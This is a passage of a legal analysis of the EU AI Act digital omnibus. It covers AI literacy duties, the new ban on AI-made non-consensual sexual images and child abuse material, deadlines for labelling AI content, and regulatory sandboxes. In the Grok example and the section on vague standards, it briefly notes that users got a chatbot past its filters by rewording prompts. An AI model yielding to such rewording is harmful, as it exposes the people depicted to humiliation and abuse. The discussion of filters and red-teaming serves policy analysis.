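In its recital, the Council also explained that it wanted Article 4a to apply as soon as the omnibus did, so that providers could use the permission to prepare. Article 10(5), which originally contained the permission, belonged to the part of the Act that the omnibus delays until December 2027 for stand-alone systems. If the permission had stayed there, the maker of a hiring program could not have relied on it to test for bias until the day the program had to comply. Parliament did not mention this timing in its recital, but it also placed the article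 in Chapter I of the Act, outside the delayed sections, so the effect would probably have been the same.

The agreement includes the Council's explanation. Providers of stand-alone systems have had the permission since 27 July 2026, about sixteen months before their other duties begin. This is one of the few parts of the omnibus that could help job applicants during the delay, but only if providers choose to start early.

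The agreement follows the Council's position on the threshold throughout. The law firm Osborne Clarke summarised the result as a return to strict necessity for both high-risk and other systems. The rule for providers of high-risk systems is therefore almost the same as in the original Act, but deployers and makers of other systems can now use the exception on the same terms.

Parliament also added a duty for the AI Office to coordinate with the data protection authorities where personal data are involved.

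### Staff training

Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff have enough "AI literacy". The Act uses this term for the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. The duty covers every AI system, not only high-risk ones, so it applies to a travel agency whose employees use a chatbot to answer customers as well as to a bank with a hiring program.

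Under the Commission's proposal, governments and the Commission would only "encourage" companies to train their staff, with courses, information and exchanges of good practice. The Commission's main reasons were that a single rule did not suit all kinds of companies and that the training duty created extra work, particularly for small ones.

The original Article 4 didn't require the same training everywhere, since companies had to take into account what their staff knew, what they used the AI for and whom it affected. The argument about a single rule is therefore not very convincing. A better objection is that nobody could be sure what a "sufficient level" of literacy was, so a cautious company might pay for courses its staff didn't need and a careless one might assume that a short email was enough.

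#### What each institution proposed

The Council accepted the Commission's approach with small additions. Companies would take the measures "within their respective roles and responsibilities". The European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states are represented, would recommend common but non-binding objectives. The Council also added a reminder that providers and deployers of high-risk systems have separate duties on training and competence.

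Those separate duties already existed, so the paragraph created no new ones. It was also less useful for providers than for deployers. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The provision the Council cited for providers, point (m) of Article 17(1), requires only a framework setting out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, and does not mention training.

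Parliament kept an AI literacy duty for all providers and deployers but softened it. They would have to take measures to "support the improvement" of their staff's AI literacy, but would not have to guarantee that any individual reached a particular level. The Commission would have to publish guidance on meeting the duty. Together with governments, it would also have to help companies, especially small ones, and promote AI literacy among the public.

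A&O Shearman called this a "genuine split" between a binding duty and soft encouragement. The EDPB and EDPS agreed with Parliament, at least on the principle. According to the National Law Review, they recommended keeping companies' obligation to ensure AI literacy.

The governments in the Council also disagreed among themselves. In the comments of February 2026, Estonia argued that AI skills matter for competitiveness and for every role in a company. It therefore asked the Council to consider how governments could help companies train their staff without taking over the responsibility from them. Ireland wanted guidance on what the change would mean for governments and for the authorities that supervise the market. This was a reasonable request, because it is hard to plan for a duty to encourage training without knowing how much encouragement is enough.

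#### What an authority could demand from an employer

The difference matters in practice when an authority asks an employer what it has done. The table compares the travel agency, whose chatbot is not high-risk, with the bank, which uses a high-risk hiring program.

| Version | Travel agency with a chatbot | Bank with a hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | Measures aimed at a sufficient level of literacy | The same, plus trained people to oversee the program |
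| Commission and Council | Nothing | Trained people to oversee the program |
| Parliament | Measures that support literacy, with no set level | The same, plus trained people to oversee the program |

Article 26(2) requires trained overseers, and this requirement would have applied under every version once the high-risk rules started. For the bank, the dispute was therefore mainly about everyone else who works with the program, such as a recruiter who reads the rankings but has no formal role in overseeing the program. For the travel agency, the dispute was about whether it had any duty at all.

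Under Parliament's wording, an authority could ask the travel agency to show what it had done for its staff. The agency would be in breach if it had done nothing, but would probably comply if it had explained how the chatbot makes mistakes and told staff to check prices and visa rules before answering a customer. If an employee still trusted a wrong answer, the authority could not treat that alone as proof that the agency had failed in its duty. It could still object to measures that plainly did not fit the work, because the agency would have to consider its staff's knowledge and how the system was used.

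Parliament's wording changes the original Act less than it may seem, because the words "to their best extent" already meant that companies did not have to guarantee a result. Parliament mainly removed the reference to a "sufficient level", so authorities would not have to decide how to measure one.

Enforcement of Article 4 is weak in any case, because the Act's list of breaches with EU-wide maximum fines for companies does not include it. For most companies, the penalty therefore depends on national law. But under the Council's version, companies could not have been penalised at all for failing to train staff, except under the high-risk duties.

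#### The agreed text

The negotiators chose Parliament's approach, which in effect became law. Under the agreement, providers and deployers must take measures to support the "development" of AI literacy among their staff. Parliament had written "improvement", but the change hardly matters. The agreement also states that companies do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

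Parliament gave up the formal guidance. Instead, the Commission must use the Act's information platform to publish practical examples of how to comply. These examples do not have to state the minimum that the law requires, so they are less useful to a company whose situation none of them resembles than to a travel agency that can copy one. The Commission and the governments must also support companies' efforts, particularly those of small companies. This is close to what Estonia had suggested in February, although its government was part of the Council that voted for encouragement alone.

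The Council kept the Board's recommendations but lost its paragraph on high-risk systems. This does not affect the duties, which are set out elsewhere in the Act. The four-column table includes a request for the Commission to suggest wording for the article, so the Commission may have had to help draft a duty it had wanted to abolish.

The agreement also undercuts the proposal's largest estimated saving, which assumed that the duty would disappear. Companies may still save something if they no longer buy courses just to be safe, but how much depends on what authorities accept as support.

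### Relief for small mid-caps

All three institutions wanted to extend some of the Act's relief for small and medium-sized companies to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. These companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and may adapt their quality management to their size if their systems still meet the requirements. Parliament added in its recital that the relief should apply "where appropriate" and without weakening protection, and the agreement keeps this caution. A&O Shearman noted that all three institutions also supported reduced penalties. Parliament made only small changes to the article on fines. The maximum fine for most companies is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide turnover, but for small and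 medium-sized companies it is the lower of the two. Many breaches carry a maximum of €15 million or 3%, so a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would risk €3 million instead of €15 million.

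## The ban on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the AI practices that the EU bans. The Commission proposed no additions to the list, but Parliament and the Council both wanted to add systems that make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. They differed on how to distinguish these systems from ordinary image generators, and only the Council wrote a separate ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

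### What prompted the ban

Around New Year 2026, after the Commission published its proposal, users of the social network X got its chatbot Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* linked the ban to this scandal.

The original AI Act offered little protection to the people shown in these images. Annex III does not list image generators, so they are usually not high-risk. The Act requires AI-generated content to be marked, but a nude picture with a label still humiliates the person in it. Other EU laws, on child sexual abuse and on violence against women, mainly target people who make or spread the material, not companies that supply the tools.

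Spain raised the idea of a ban in the Council. Other governments commented on it in February, in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Ireland supported a ban covering both kinds of material but asked for careful drafting "to avoid any unintended consequences". Slovenia supported Spain's aim but warned against duplicating existing EU law. Belgium agreed that the problem required action but did not want to delay the omnibus, and it was waiting for the Council's lawyers' opinion on including the ban. Finland did not want any new bans in the omnibus.

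Belgium had reason to wait for the lawyers, because the omnibus was supposed to make the AI Act easier to apply, and a new ban does not obviously do that. In its recital, the Council argues that the ban addresses "implementation challenges" by clarifying what providers and deployers must do. This argument is weak, since there was no such duty to clarify until the Council and Parliament created it. The Council's argument about harm, also in the recital, is stronger.

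### The two versions side by side

The wording below comes from the four-column table and may include changes the Council made in April. The Council's March position already covered both non-consensual sexual content and child sexual abuse material, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*.

| Point | Parliament | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the material | Realistic images and videos | Realistic images, videos, audio and similar material |
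| What it shows | Sexually explicit activities or the intimate parts of an identifiable person | The same |
| Child sexual abuse material | Not named | A separate ban |
| What the system does | Alters, manipulates or generates the material | Is capable of generating, manipulating or reproducing it |
| Banned acts | Placing on the market, putting into service, use | The same |
| Consent | Not defined | Freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit |
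| Safeguards | Exemption for providers and deployers with effective safety measures | No ban if safeguards are effective, unless the system is intended for such material |
| Other limits | Providers may develop the capabilities | A defence under national law, for child sexual abuse material only; a list of permitted nude content |

Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use or starting to use it oneself. Both acts mainly concern providers, while the ban on use concerns deployers. The AI Act does not regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so neither version of the ban would probably have covered someone who used an app at home to make a fake nude image from a classmate's photograph. That person's conduct would be a matter for criminal law, while the AI Act would apply to the company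 that supplied the app.

Software can clone a colleague's voice to fake an audio recording of them having sex. The Council's ban would have covered such a recording, but Parliament's would not have.

A breach of Article 5 carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for most companies, so the limits of the ban mattered to providers of ordinary image generators.

### Parliament's ban and its exemption

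Parliament's version starts out very broad. It covers any AI system that produces realistic sexual images or videos of an identifiable person without that person's consent, which most good image generators would do if they had no safeguards.

Parliament therefore added an exemption for providers and deployers who have "effective safety measures" in place. The measures must prevent such depictions and continue to prevent misuse after the system is on the market. A recital mentions technical and organisational measures but gives no examples.

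A further sentence allowed providers to develop models with these capabilities. A company could train a model that can depict naked bodies, for instance for medical teaching, as long as the company stopped users from depicting real people naked without their consent.

#### Whether Parliament's ban covered child sexual abuse material

Accounts differ on whether Parliament's mandate banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Some commentators wrote that both institutions had banned such systems. Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus Update* (2026) presented this ban as the Council's proposal. The summary in Parliament's legislative observatory, its official record of legislative files, describes only a ban on depictions without consent.

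The operative article in Parliament's text has no clause on child sexual abuse material and does not refer to the EU directive that defines it. Parliament's ban would still have covered some of this material, because it applied to images of identifiable people, including children. If an app undresses a photograph of a real pupil, the result shows that pupil's intimate parts, and no authority would accept that the child had validly consented. But a realistic picture of a child who does not exist shows no identifiable person who could give or refuse consent, so a system that made only such pictures would have been outside the ban.

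Parliament does not seem to have left out child sexual abuse material because it objected to banning it. In the European Parliament's press release on the May deal, McNamara called the ban on nudification apps a key part of the mandate and added, "of course", the creation of child sexual abuse material. Making and sharing such material was already a crime under the national laws that implement the directive, but Parliament's text had no rule for the companies that supply the tools.

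### The Council's test of capability

The Council banned systems "capable of" producing the material. On its own, that phrase would have covered nearly every image generator, so the Council added a paragraph that defines it. A system counts as capable in either of two situations:

1. Producing the material is the intended purpose of the system.
2. The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome of the way the system is built, users can obtain it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks effective safeguards.

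In the second situation, safeguards count as effective only if they reliably prevent the output and reliably correct any observed or reported misuse. A provider that blocks most requests but ignores complaints about the rest would not meet this standard.

An indecent picture that a generator produced once and nobody could produce again would not meet the "reproducible" test. Under the Council's recital, however, an output can be reproducible even if users need particular prompts, several variations or repeated attempts to get it.

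Parliament's exemption and the Council's test would often have led to the same result, but they probably put the burden of proof on different parties. A company that relies on an exemption normally has to show that it qualifies, so under Parliament's text the provider would have had to prove that its measures worked. The Council's text made the lack of effective safeguards part of the definition of a banned system, so the authority would have had to prove that effective safeguards were lacking.

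#### Realism

Both institutions limited the ban on non-consensual material to realistic depictions, but only the Council explained what "realistic" means. Under its recital, a depiction is realistic if it shows the person and their body in a credible, lifelike way. The setting does not have to be credible, so a photorealistic nude of a person on the moon would count. A depiction is not realistic if the body is cartoonish or physically impossible.

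The picture also does not have to match the person's real body. An undressing app has no image of the body under the clothes, so it generates one and attaches it to a real face. Otherwise, the app's provider could argue that the picture doesn't show *that person's* intimate parts. Parliament's text did not address this argument, although a court would probably have rejected it.

The exclusion of physically impossible bodies could also cause a smaller problem. Image generators sometimes draw a hand with six fingers, and a provider should not escape the ban because of such an error. The Council presumably meant the exclusion to cover deliberate distortions.

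#### Consent

Parliament required consent without defining it. The Council took its five conditions for consent from EU data protection law and added that the person must consent to the particular generation, manipulation or reproduction. Posting a holiday photograph, or having once agreed to pose nude for a photographer, therefore does not count as consent to an AI-made picture.

A provider usually cannot tell from an uploaded photograph whether the person in it consents. Under the Council's recital, a system that allows intimate content should therefore include a reliable way to demonstrate consent, for example by combining the user's consent with account authentication and controlled uploading. This could work for people who make pictures of themselves, but it works less well for pictures of somebody else, because that person's consent is needed rather than the user's.

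#### The exception for criminal investigators

When the ambassadors endorsed the Council's mandate on 13 March, the draft did not yet include an exception for police work. According to MLex, this last-minute addition would let the police generate synthetic child sexual abuse material to infiltrate paedophile networks. Such networks may demand material from newcomers as proof that they are not police officers, and synthetic images would let an officer meet that demand without using images of a real victim.

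The Council's ban on child sexual abuse material does not apply where a "without right" defence exists under national law. The phrase comes from the EU directive on child sexual abuse, which requires governments to punish people who handle the material "without right", so it does not cover someone with legal authority to handle it. The Council's article does not mention the police, but its recital gives the example of authorities that generate the material to conduct criminal proceedings or to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

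The exception therefore gives investigators no new powers. Police still cannot generate such pictures if their country's law does not allow it, so a company could lawfully supply the same software to the police in one member state but not in another. The exception also applies only to the ban on child sexual abuse material. A sexual image of a real, identifiable child would also fall under the ban on non-consensual material, for which the Council provided no such exception. That limit makes sense because the exception is meant to let officers work without harming a real child.

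Parliament's text contained no exception for investigators. Investigators would not have needed one for systems that make pictures of invented children, because the text did not ban those systems.

### Three systems under the two texts

#### An app sold for undressing photographs

Both texts ban this app. The seller could not use Parliament's exemption, because a filter that stopped the app from undressing people would remove its only function. The app's advertising would probably be enough to ban it under the Council's test, since a system's intended purpose under the AI Act depends partly on the provider's instructions and promotional material.

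The seller might claim that the app is only for people who want to undress photographs of themselves, and make every customer tick a box to confirm consent. This might cast doubt on the intended purpose, but the Council's text would still ban the app, because customers will foreseeably upload pictures of other people, the app will undress them every time, and a tick box does not reliably prevent that. Parliament's text should lead to the same result, but it gives an authority less to rely on because it doesn't specify how a provider should establish consent.

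#### A general image generator with weak filters

A chatbot might refuse a plain request for a nude picture of a named actress but comply after the user rewords it a few times. Grok is an example of this kind of chatbot because its maker offers it as a general assistant, although Agence Europe's headline called it a "digital nudifier".

Both texts would probably ban the chatbot until the provider had improved the filters. Parliament's exemption uses the standard "effective", and few people would call a filter effective if users could get around it by rewording a prompt. The Council's recital covers prompt variations directly.

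Both texts banned the *use* of a prohibited system, whatever the deployer used it for. A business customer of the chatbot, such as an advertising agency that used it for pictures of garden furniture, might therefore have broken the law without ever making an indecent picture. Parliament's exemption for deployers would not clearly have helped, because the agency had put no safety measures in place itself.

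The Council's text also had the opposite gap, because a system with effective safeguards did not count as capable of producing the material. If a studio got around the safeguards and made nude pictures of a client, it would not have been using a banned system. Under Parliament's text, the studio would probably have broken the law, because it could not claim to have prevented the depictions.

#### An open-weight model altered by a user

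The developer of an open-weight model publishes it for anyone to download, run and retrain on their own computer. A developer could remove sexual images from the training data and add a filter, and a user could then retrain the model on nude photographs and switch the filter off.

The ban covers AI systems. Under the AI Act, a model alone is not a system, but it becomes part of one when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only the model may therefore be outside the ban. A developer that publishes the model with a working image tool is covered, even if both are open source, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to the practices in Article 5.

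Under the Council's text, whether the ban applies to a developer that publishes such a tool depends on whether the user had to make a "significant technical modification". Retraining the model on a new set of images probably qualifies. Deleting the line of code that runs the filter probably does not, and a developer whose only safeguard is so easy to remove would have trouble calling it effective. A ready-made add-on is harder to classify because training one takes skill and equipment, but other users can install it in minutes.

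Parliament's text had no such limit. It required measures that continuously prevent misuse after release, which a developer cannot ensure for copies on other people's computers. The Council's text had a milder form of this problem because its safeguards also had to correct observed or reported misuse "reliably".

The user who altered the model becomes the provider of a banned system if he offers the result to others. If he uses it in a business, he falls under the ban on use. If he keeps it for private use, the AI Act probably does not apply to him.

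### Objections to the ban

#### Vague standards

A provider cannot tell from the phrase "effective safety measures" how often its filter may fail. If a single failure makes a filter ineffective, no general image generator can stay on the market, because users keep finding new ways around filters. But if a serious attempt at filtering is enough, a chatbot with weak filters may be lawful. Ireland's request for careful drafting was reasonable, given the fines.

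The Council's recital lists possible safeguards. A provider can clean its training data, train the model to refuse, check prompts and outputs, restrict certain uses, detect abuse and act on complaints. The Council also described the ban as an obligation "of means rather than ends", so a provider has to take the right measures but does not have to guarantee the result. But the Council's article required effective safeguards that "reliably" prevent the output, which sounds much like requiring a guarantee.

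A numerical limit would be clearer, but it would quickly become outdated as models and evasion techniques change. It would also be odd for a law to treat some number of fake nude images as acceptable. EU product safety law also relies on general standards, which regulators and courts make more precise over time.

The omnibus delays the high-risk rules because standards are late, yet it adds a ban whose safeguards also lack a harmonised standard. Providers of general image generators can fairly object that this is inconsistent. The objection is weaker for undressing apps, which can be recognised without a standard and would have stayed legal if legislators had waited for one.

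#### Free expression

People also make nude images for art, medicine and satire. Because a provider risks a large fine only if it blocks too little, it may well refuse all nudity. The ban would then also affect a painter who asks for a classical nude.

Parliament's recital stated that the ban does not affect freedom of expression or the freedom of the arts and sciences. That is a principle rather than a rule that a provider can apply to a request. The Council went further and listed permitted content in the article itself:

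- nude content that shows no identifiable person;
- realistic pictures of partly naked people that do not reveal intimate parts;
- non-realistic artistic nudes;
- satirical works that do not realistically show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity.

This list gives satirists little room, because they may use AI to make a crude cartoon of a naked president but not a picture that looks like a photograph. The Council defended the restriction by pointing out that it affects only one means of creating content; a satirist can still draw the president by hand. This is a good defence of the ban on realistic images, which can do the same damage even when they are meant as a joke, but providers still have an incentive to block too much.

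The limits also leave some victims outside the ban's protection. Many Grok users asked for images of women in bikinis, but a realistic picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini reveals no intimate parts. Neither version would have banned a system for making such a picture, unless the picture also showed sexually explicit activity. It may still breach data protection law or the colleague's right to her own image.

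#### Open-source release

The developer of an open-weight image tool cannot fix copies that other people have already downloaded. If the law requires developers to continuously prevent banned images, the safest choice is to withhold the weights and offer the tool only through a website. That would favour large companies that can run such a service, and researchers would lose models they can inspect.

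On the other hand, developers know before release that they will lose control, so they can reasonably be expected to do more beforehand, above all by not combining sexual images and pictures of children in the same training data. A model that has never learned to depict naked bodies is harder to misuse than one with a removable filter. Still, a duty to correct misuse makes sense only where the developer has some way to do so, and neither mandate made that distinction.

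#### Duplication of existing law

Slovenia was concerned that other EU laws already deal with such content. The directive on violence against women, for example, requires governments to punish people who make and publish sexual deepfakes. But prosecutors have to find each offender, often after the image has already caused harm. A ban on the tool applies earlier and to fewer targets. Belgium made a similar point when it asked for protection in advance.

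The overlap is larger for companies that use a system to make the material themselves, because they may break both the AI Act and criminal law by doing so. The negotiators dealt with this in a recital, under which the ban does not prevent criminal prosecution. But if a penalty under the AI Act is criminal in nature, governments must respect the rule against punishing anyone twice for the same conduct.

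### The agreed text

The agreement of May 2026 follows the Council's structure, with separate points for non-consensual material and child sexual abuse material. The negotiators removed Parliament's article, although its sentence about developing capabilities remains in a recital. They dropped the word "capable" but kept most of the underlying test. They also dropped "reproducing", which might have covered a system that only copies an existing picture.

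#### Separate rules for providers and deployers

The most useful change is that the final law clearly separates the rules for providers from those for deployers. A provider may not place a system on the market or put it into service if the system is intended to make the banned material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to make the material.

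Under this division, the advertising agency can keep using a chatbot with weak filters for its furniture pictures, even though the provider should not have put it on the market in that state. The division also closes the gap in the Council's text, because a studio that evades good safeguards to make nude pictures of a client is now in breach. Inside Privacy's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the ban does not cover accidental generation, so a deployer who asks for a beach scene and gets an indecent picture has not broken it.

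#### "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards

The negotiators replaced "effective" with "reasonable and adequate". According to the recital, a measure must be reasonable for the specific system. It is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or sufficiently reduces its likelihood. A provider must consider foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around the safeguards without significant technical modification.

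This standard is easier to meet than the one in either mandate, and it answers part of the objection about vagueness. A filter may now fail sometimes, provided it is about as good as the best available. The standard will also rise without a new law, because providers have to keep up when better filters appear. But the article still requires safeguards "to reliably prevent" the material, while the recital requires only a sufficient reduction. Authorities will have to decide how many failures are compatible with both.

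The recital also takes account of open-source release by requiring providers to correct misuse only as far as is reasonable given how they distribute the system. A company that runs a chatbot on its own website can be expected to track misuse and block the methods users discover. The developer of a downloadable tool can improve the next version but does not have to retrieve the old one. If a user retrains the tool on nude photographs, the developer probably does not breach the ban as long as its original safeguards were reasonable and adequate.

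The agreement keeps the Council's five conditions for consent. The recital requires a means of collecting and demonstrating the consent of the depicted person, which is better than the Council's reference to the user's consent. Unfortunately, it applies this requirement to systems intended for material "falling under this prohibition", and the article bans those systems whatever their safeguards. The requirement is presumably meant for systems intended for intimate images in general, such as an app that adults use to make pictures of themselves.

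#### What counts as an intimate image

The final recital lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. A picture of a colleague in an ordinary swimsuit is therefore still outside the ban, but a picture of the same colleague in a thong might fall within it.

The Council's list of permitted nude content moved from the article to the recital and no longer includes satire. This omission has little practical effect, because the list protected only satire that was not realistic, and the article covers only realistic material.

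A new rule on editing existing intimate pictures replaces the list in the article. An AI system does not "manipulate" material in the banned sense if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. Software may brighten such a picture, replace the background or add a heading. Without this rule, ordinary photo editors might have needed proof of consent for such edits.

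Face-swap software can put a real person's face on a performer in an existing pornographic video. A provider could argue that this does not "manipulate" anything under the rule, because the video shows the same bodies and acts as before. The argument should fail, because the software *generates* a realistic depiction of a new person engaged in sexual activity, and the rule limits only the meaning of manipulation. Mentioning face swaps in the recital would have been safer.

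#### Exceptions for medicine and safety testing

Medical software also produces realistic images of intimate parts, for example in mammograms. The ban does not cover these images if the patient explicitly consents. The recital adds an exception for patients who cannot consent, such as an unconscious person in an emergency. Medical professionals may then use the system for diagnosis and treatment, within the limits of medical and data protection law. Neither mandate had mentioned this problem, although the bans in both could have covered an emergency scan.

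The exception for investigators stays as the Council wrote it, but the recital now also mentions red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and other evaluations that check whether a system complies with the ban. Without such tests, a provider can hardly know whether its safeguards against child sexual abuse material work.

This addition may help testers less than it seems to, because the exception still depends on a defence under national law, which a recital to the AI Act cannot create. In a country whose criminal law makes no allowance for such tests, a tester who generates the material might commit an offence while checking that the provider complies with EU law. Providers will need to know the law of the country where the testing takes place. The ban on non-consensual material has no exception for testing, but one is less necessary there because testers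 can use photographs of consenting volunteers.

#### The start date

The two bans have applied since 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026), while the original bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. Providers of image generators had a little over four months after the omnibus took effect to improve their safeguards. Undressing apps stayed outside Article 5 during that period, but having been on the market earlier does not exempt them from the bans, because the exemption for older high-risk systems does not cover banned practices.

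## Dates for labelling AI-generated content and for national test environments

A company whose image generator complies with the new ban on sexual deepfakes must still mark the images it produces as AI-generated. Parliament wanted to give companies with existing generators three more months to do this, while the Council wanted to give them six. The two institutions also differed on when national authorities must open regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new AI under supervision.

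### What providers have to mark

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. This includes providers of general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

Providers can mark AI-generated content in several ways. They can add a note to a picture's metadata, the descriptive information stored in the file. This is easy to do, but a screenshot will not include the note. A watermark, which changes the pixels in a pattern that people cannot see, is harder to lose. To watermark text, the system usually favours certain words slightly, and a detector built for that pattern checks whether they appear more often than chance would explain. This works poorly on short passages, and paraphrasing weakens it.

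The Act requires solutions that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it does not prescribe a method. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input, as well as systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime.

Deployers have a different duty under Article 50(4). They must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written texts, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. If a campaign group publishes a realistic fake video of a minister, it must tell viewers that the video is fake, and the provider of the video generator must have put a mark in the file.

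The omnibus gave only providers extra time to mark AI-generated content. Deployers still had to start labelling on 2 August 2026, the original date. For a few months, a deployer such as a campaign group therefore had to label a video that might not contain the provider's mark.

### Which systems got extra time

The extra time was for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. Providers of newer systems had to mark their output from the first day. The table shows when two image generators would have had to comply, one released on 1 July 2026 and the other on 1 September.

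| Version of the law | July generator | September generator |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Commission and Council | 2 February 2027 | 1 September 2026 |
| Parliament | 2 November 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Agreement | 2 December 2026 | 1 September 2026 |

The provider of the July generator could have supplied unmarked pictures for seven months under the Council's text and for four under Parliament's. Its competitor would have had no such period under any version. An unmarked picture in October 2026 could therefore have come from a camera or, lawfully, from the July generator.

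This extension is stricter than the exemption for older high-risk systems, which lasts as long as their design does not change significantly. Every generator must eventually comply, even if its provider never changes it.

However, the omnibus does not cover the case where the provider of the July generator releases a new version in September. The recital under which later units of the same "type and model" keep their exemption applies only to high-risk systems. The provider could have argued that the new version was the same system and had until December, while an authority could have argued that it was a new system and needed marks at once. The question mattered for only four months, but companies update image generators often enough for it to come up.

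### Three months or six

The Commission justified the extension by saying that providers needed time to adapt "without disrupting the market". Parliament and the Council both kept this sentence. The four-column table shows that Parliament's only change to the recital was to shorten the period from six months to three, so its mandate contains no argument for the shorter period. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) records that the committees had already chosen three months on 18 March.

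The best argument for more time was that the detailed guidance was late. Article 50(2) is short, and a voluntary code of practice was supposed to set out the practical steps. When the two institutions adopted their mandates in March, the code was only in its second draft. The European Commission (2026) was collecting comments on it until 30 March and planned to finish the code before 2 August.

The European Commission published the final code on 10 June, according to its *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). A provider that waited for the code had less than eight weeks until the original date. Parliament's date would have given that provider nearly five months, and the Council's nearly eight months.

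Businesses had asked for later dates. Marking the output of an existing product can take considerable work, because the provider has to choose a method, build it into every version that customers use, and test whether the marks survive cropping or compression.

But the code was just as late for the provider of the September generator, who got no extra time. Parliament and the Council must therefore have thought that marking was feasible by August, at least for a new product. Changing an existing product is harder because customers have built their own software around it. That may justify a few extra months, but not obviously six, since a provider can often add a watermark after the system has made the picture.

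A long extension would also have postponed most of the duty's effect. Nearly all the generators people used in August 2026 were already on the market, so the systems with extra time produced most of the unmarked content. Providers had also known about the duty since 2024.

Text was the hardest case, because some people feared that watermarks would make AI writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that experts rejected this claim and that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its Claude models. A large provider could thus describe its method more than two months before Parliament's date. This partly supports the shorter period, though a small company without its own researchers may need longer.

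### The status of the code

A company can follow the code and still break the law. Under the final recital, codes of this kind have "limited legal effect" and, unlike a harmonised standard, do not create a presumption that a company complies. The law firm Jones Day nevertheless expected the code to become an important reference point (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). An authority will probably more readily accept a method that the code describes than one that a company invented.

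The two mandates differed on who should check whether the code is good enough:

- The Commission's proposal allowed the Commission to assess whether following the code was adequate for compliance with the marking duty.
- Parliament made this assessment compulsory.
- The Council left it optional, but involved the European Artificial Intelligence Board and added the deployers' labelling duty.

The agreement combines the two. The Commission must assess the code for both duties and take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. If it finds the code inadequate, it may adopt binding common rules, which gives providers a reason to take the voluntary code seriously.

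The recital on this change is confusing because it states that the omnibus removes the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts (binding detailed rules) under this article, yet the article still lets the Commission adopt one if a code is inadequate. The recital presumably refers to the old power to approve a code by implementing act.

### The agreed date and what followed

The negotiators settled on 2 December 2026 for marking AI-generated content, one month after Parliament's date and two months before the Council's. The Council had also proposed 2 February 2027 as the start of the ban on sexual deepfakes, and the agreement moved that to 2 December too. Providers of existing image generators therefore needed both the marking and the new safeguards in place by the same day.

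The omnibus took effect just in time for the extension to apply. The other transparency duties started on 2 August, as Constantin (2026) had reported shortly before in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*.

The extension ended on schedule. On 2 December, Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that providers who fail to mark their output now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The same day, the Chinese news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网科技, 2026) corrected earlier Chinese reports that had put the maximum at 7%, the figure for banned practices.

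According to 凤凰网科技, common EU technical standards for marking and detailed rules on making detection tools work together were still being prepared, so companies did not know which standard to follow in some situations. The lack of standards was the main reason for delaying the high-risk rules by at least a year, but it did not stop the marking duty from starting. The difference is defensible, because a provider can watermark a picture without a common standard. Common standards matter more for detection, because if every provider uses its own watermark, a newspaper checking a photograph may need a separate detector for each.

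Enforcement also depends on national authorities, some of which were just starting work. 凤凰网科技 reported that an office under Poland's digital ministry had opened on 28 October, with powers to inspect companies, order corrections and impose fines.

### What regulatory sandboxes are for

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time before selling it, while an authority supervises and advises. For example, a start-up writing a program that ranks job applicants would apply to the national authority and agree on a plan with it. The start-up could then train the program, check it for bias and perhaps try it out with a real employer. At the end, the authority would write a report on the results, and the start-up could use this report to help show that the program meets the Act's requirements.

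If the start-up keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaches of the AI Act during the project. The start-up is still liable for harm to other people, such as applicants the program treats unfairly.

The original Act required every member state to have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026, as the law firm CMS noted. Member states may set one up jointly.

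The European Commission has to write the detailed rules for sandboxes. It published a draft in December 2025 and asked for comments by January, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). In the draft, it wanted each country to have a sandbox with national coverage, open to any provider that met the conditions. It also encouraged pilot projects in countries that had not yet formally designated their authorities, which suggests it did not expect every country to be ready.

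### The deadline for national sandboxes

The Commission's proposal and Parliament's mandate both kept the August 2026 deadline for national test environments, while the Council moved it to 2 December 2027. The law firm Lewis Silkin listed the Council's date in a comparison dated 1 April, so it was already in the Council's position before the revision later that month.

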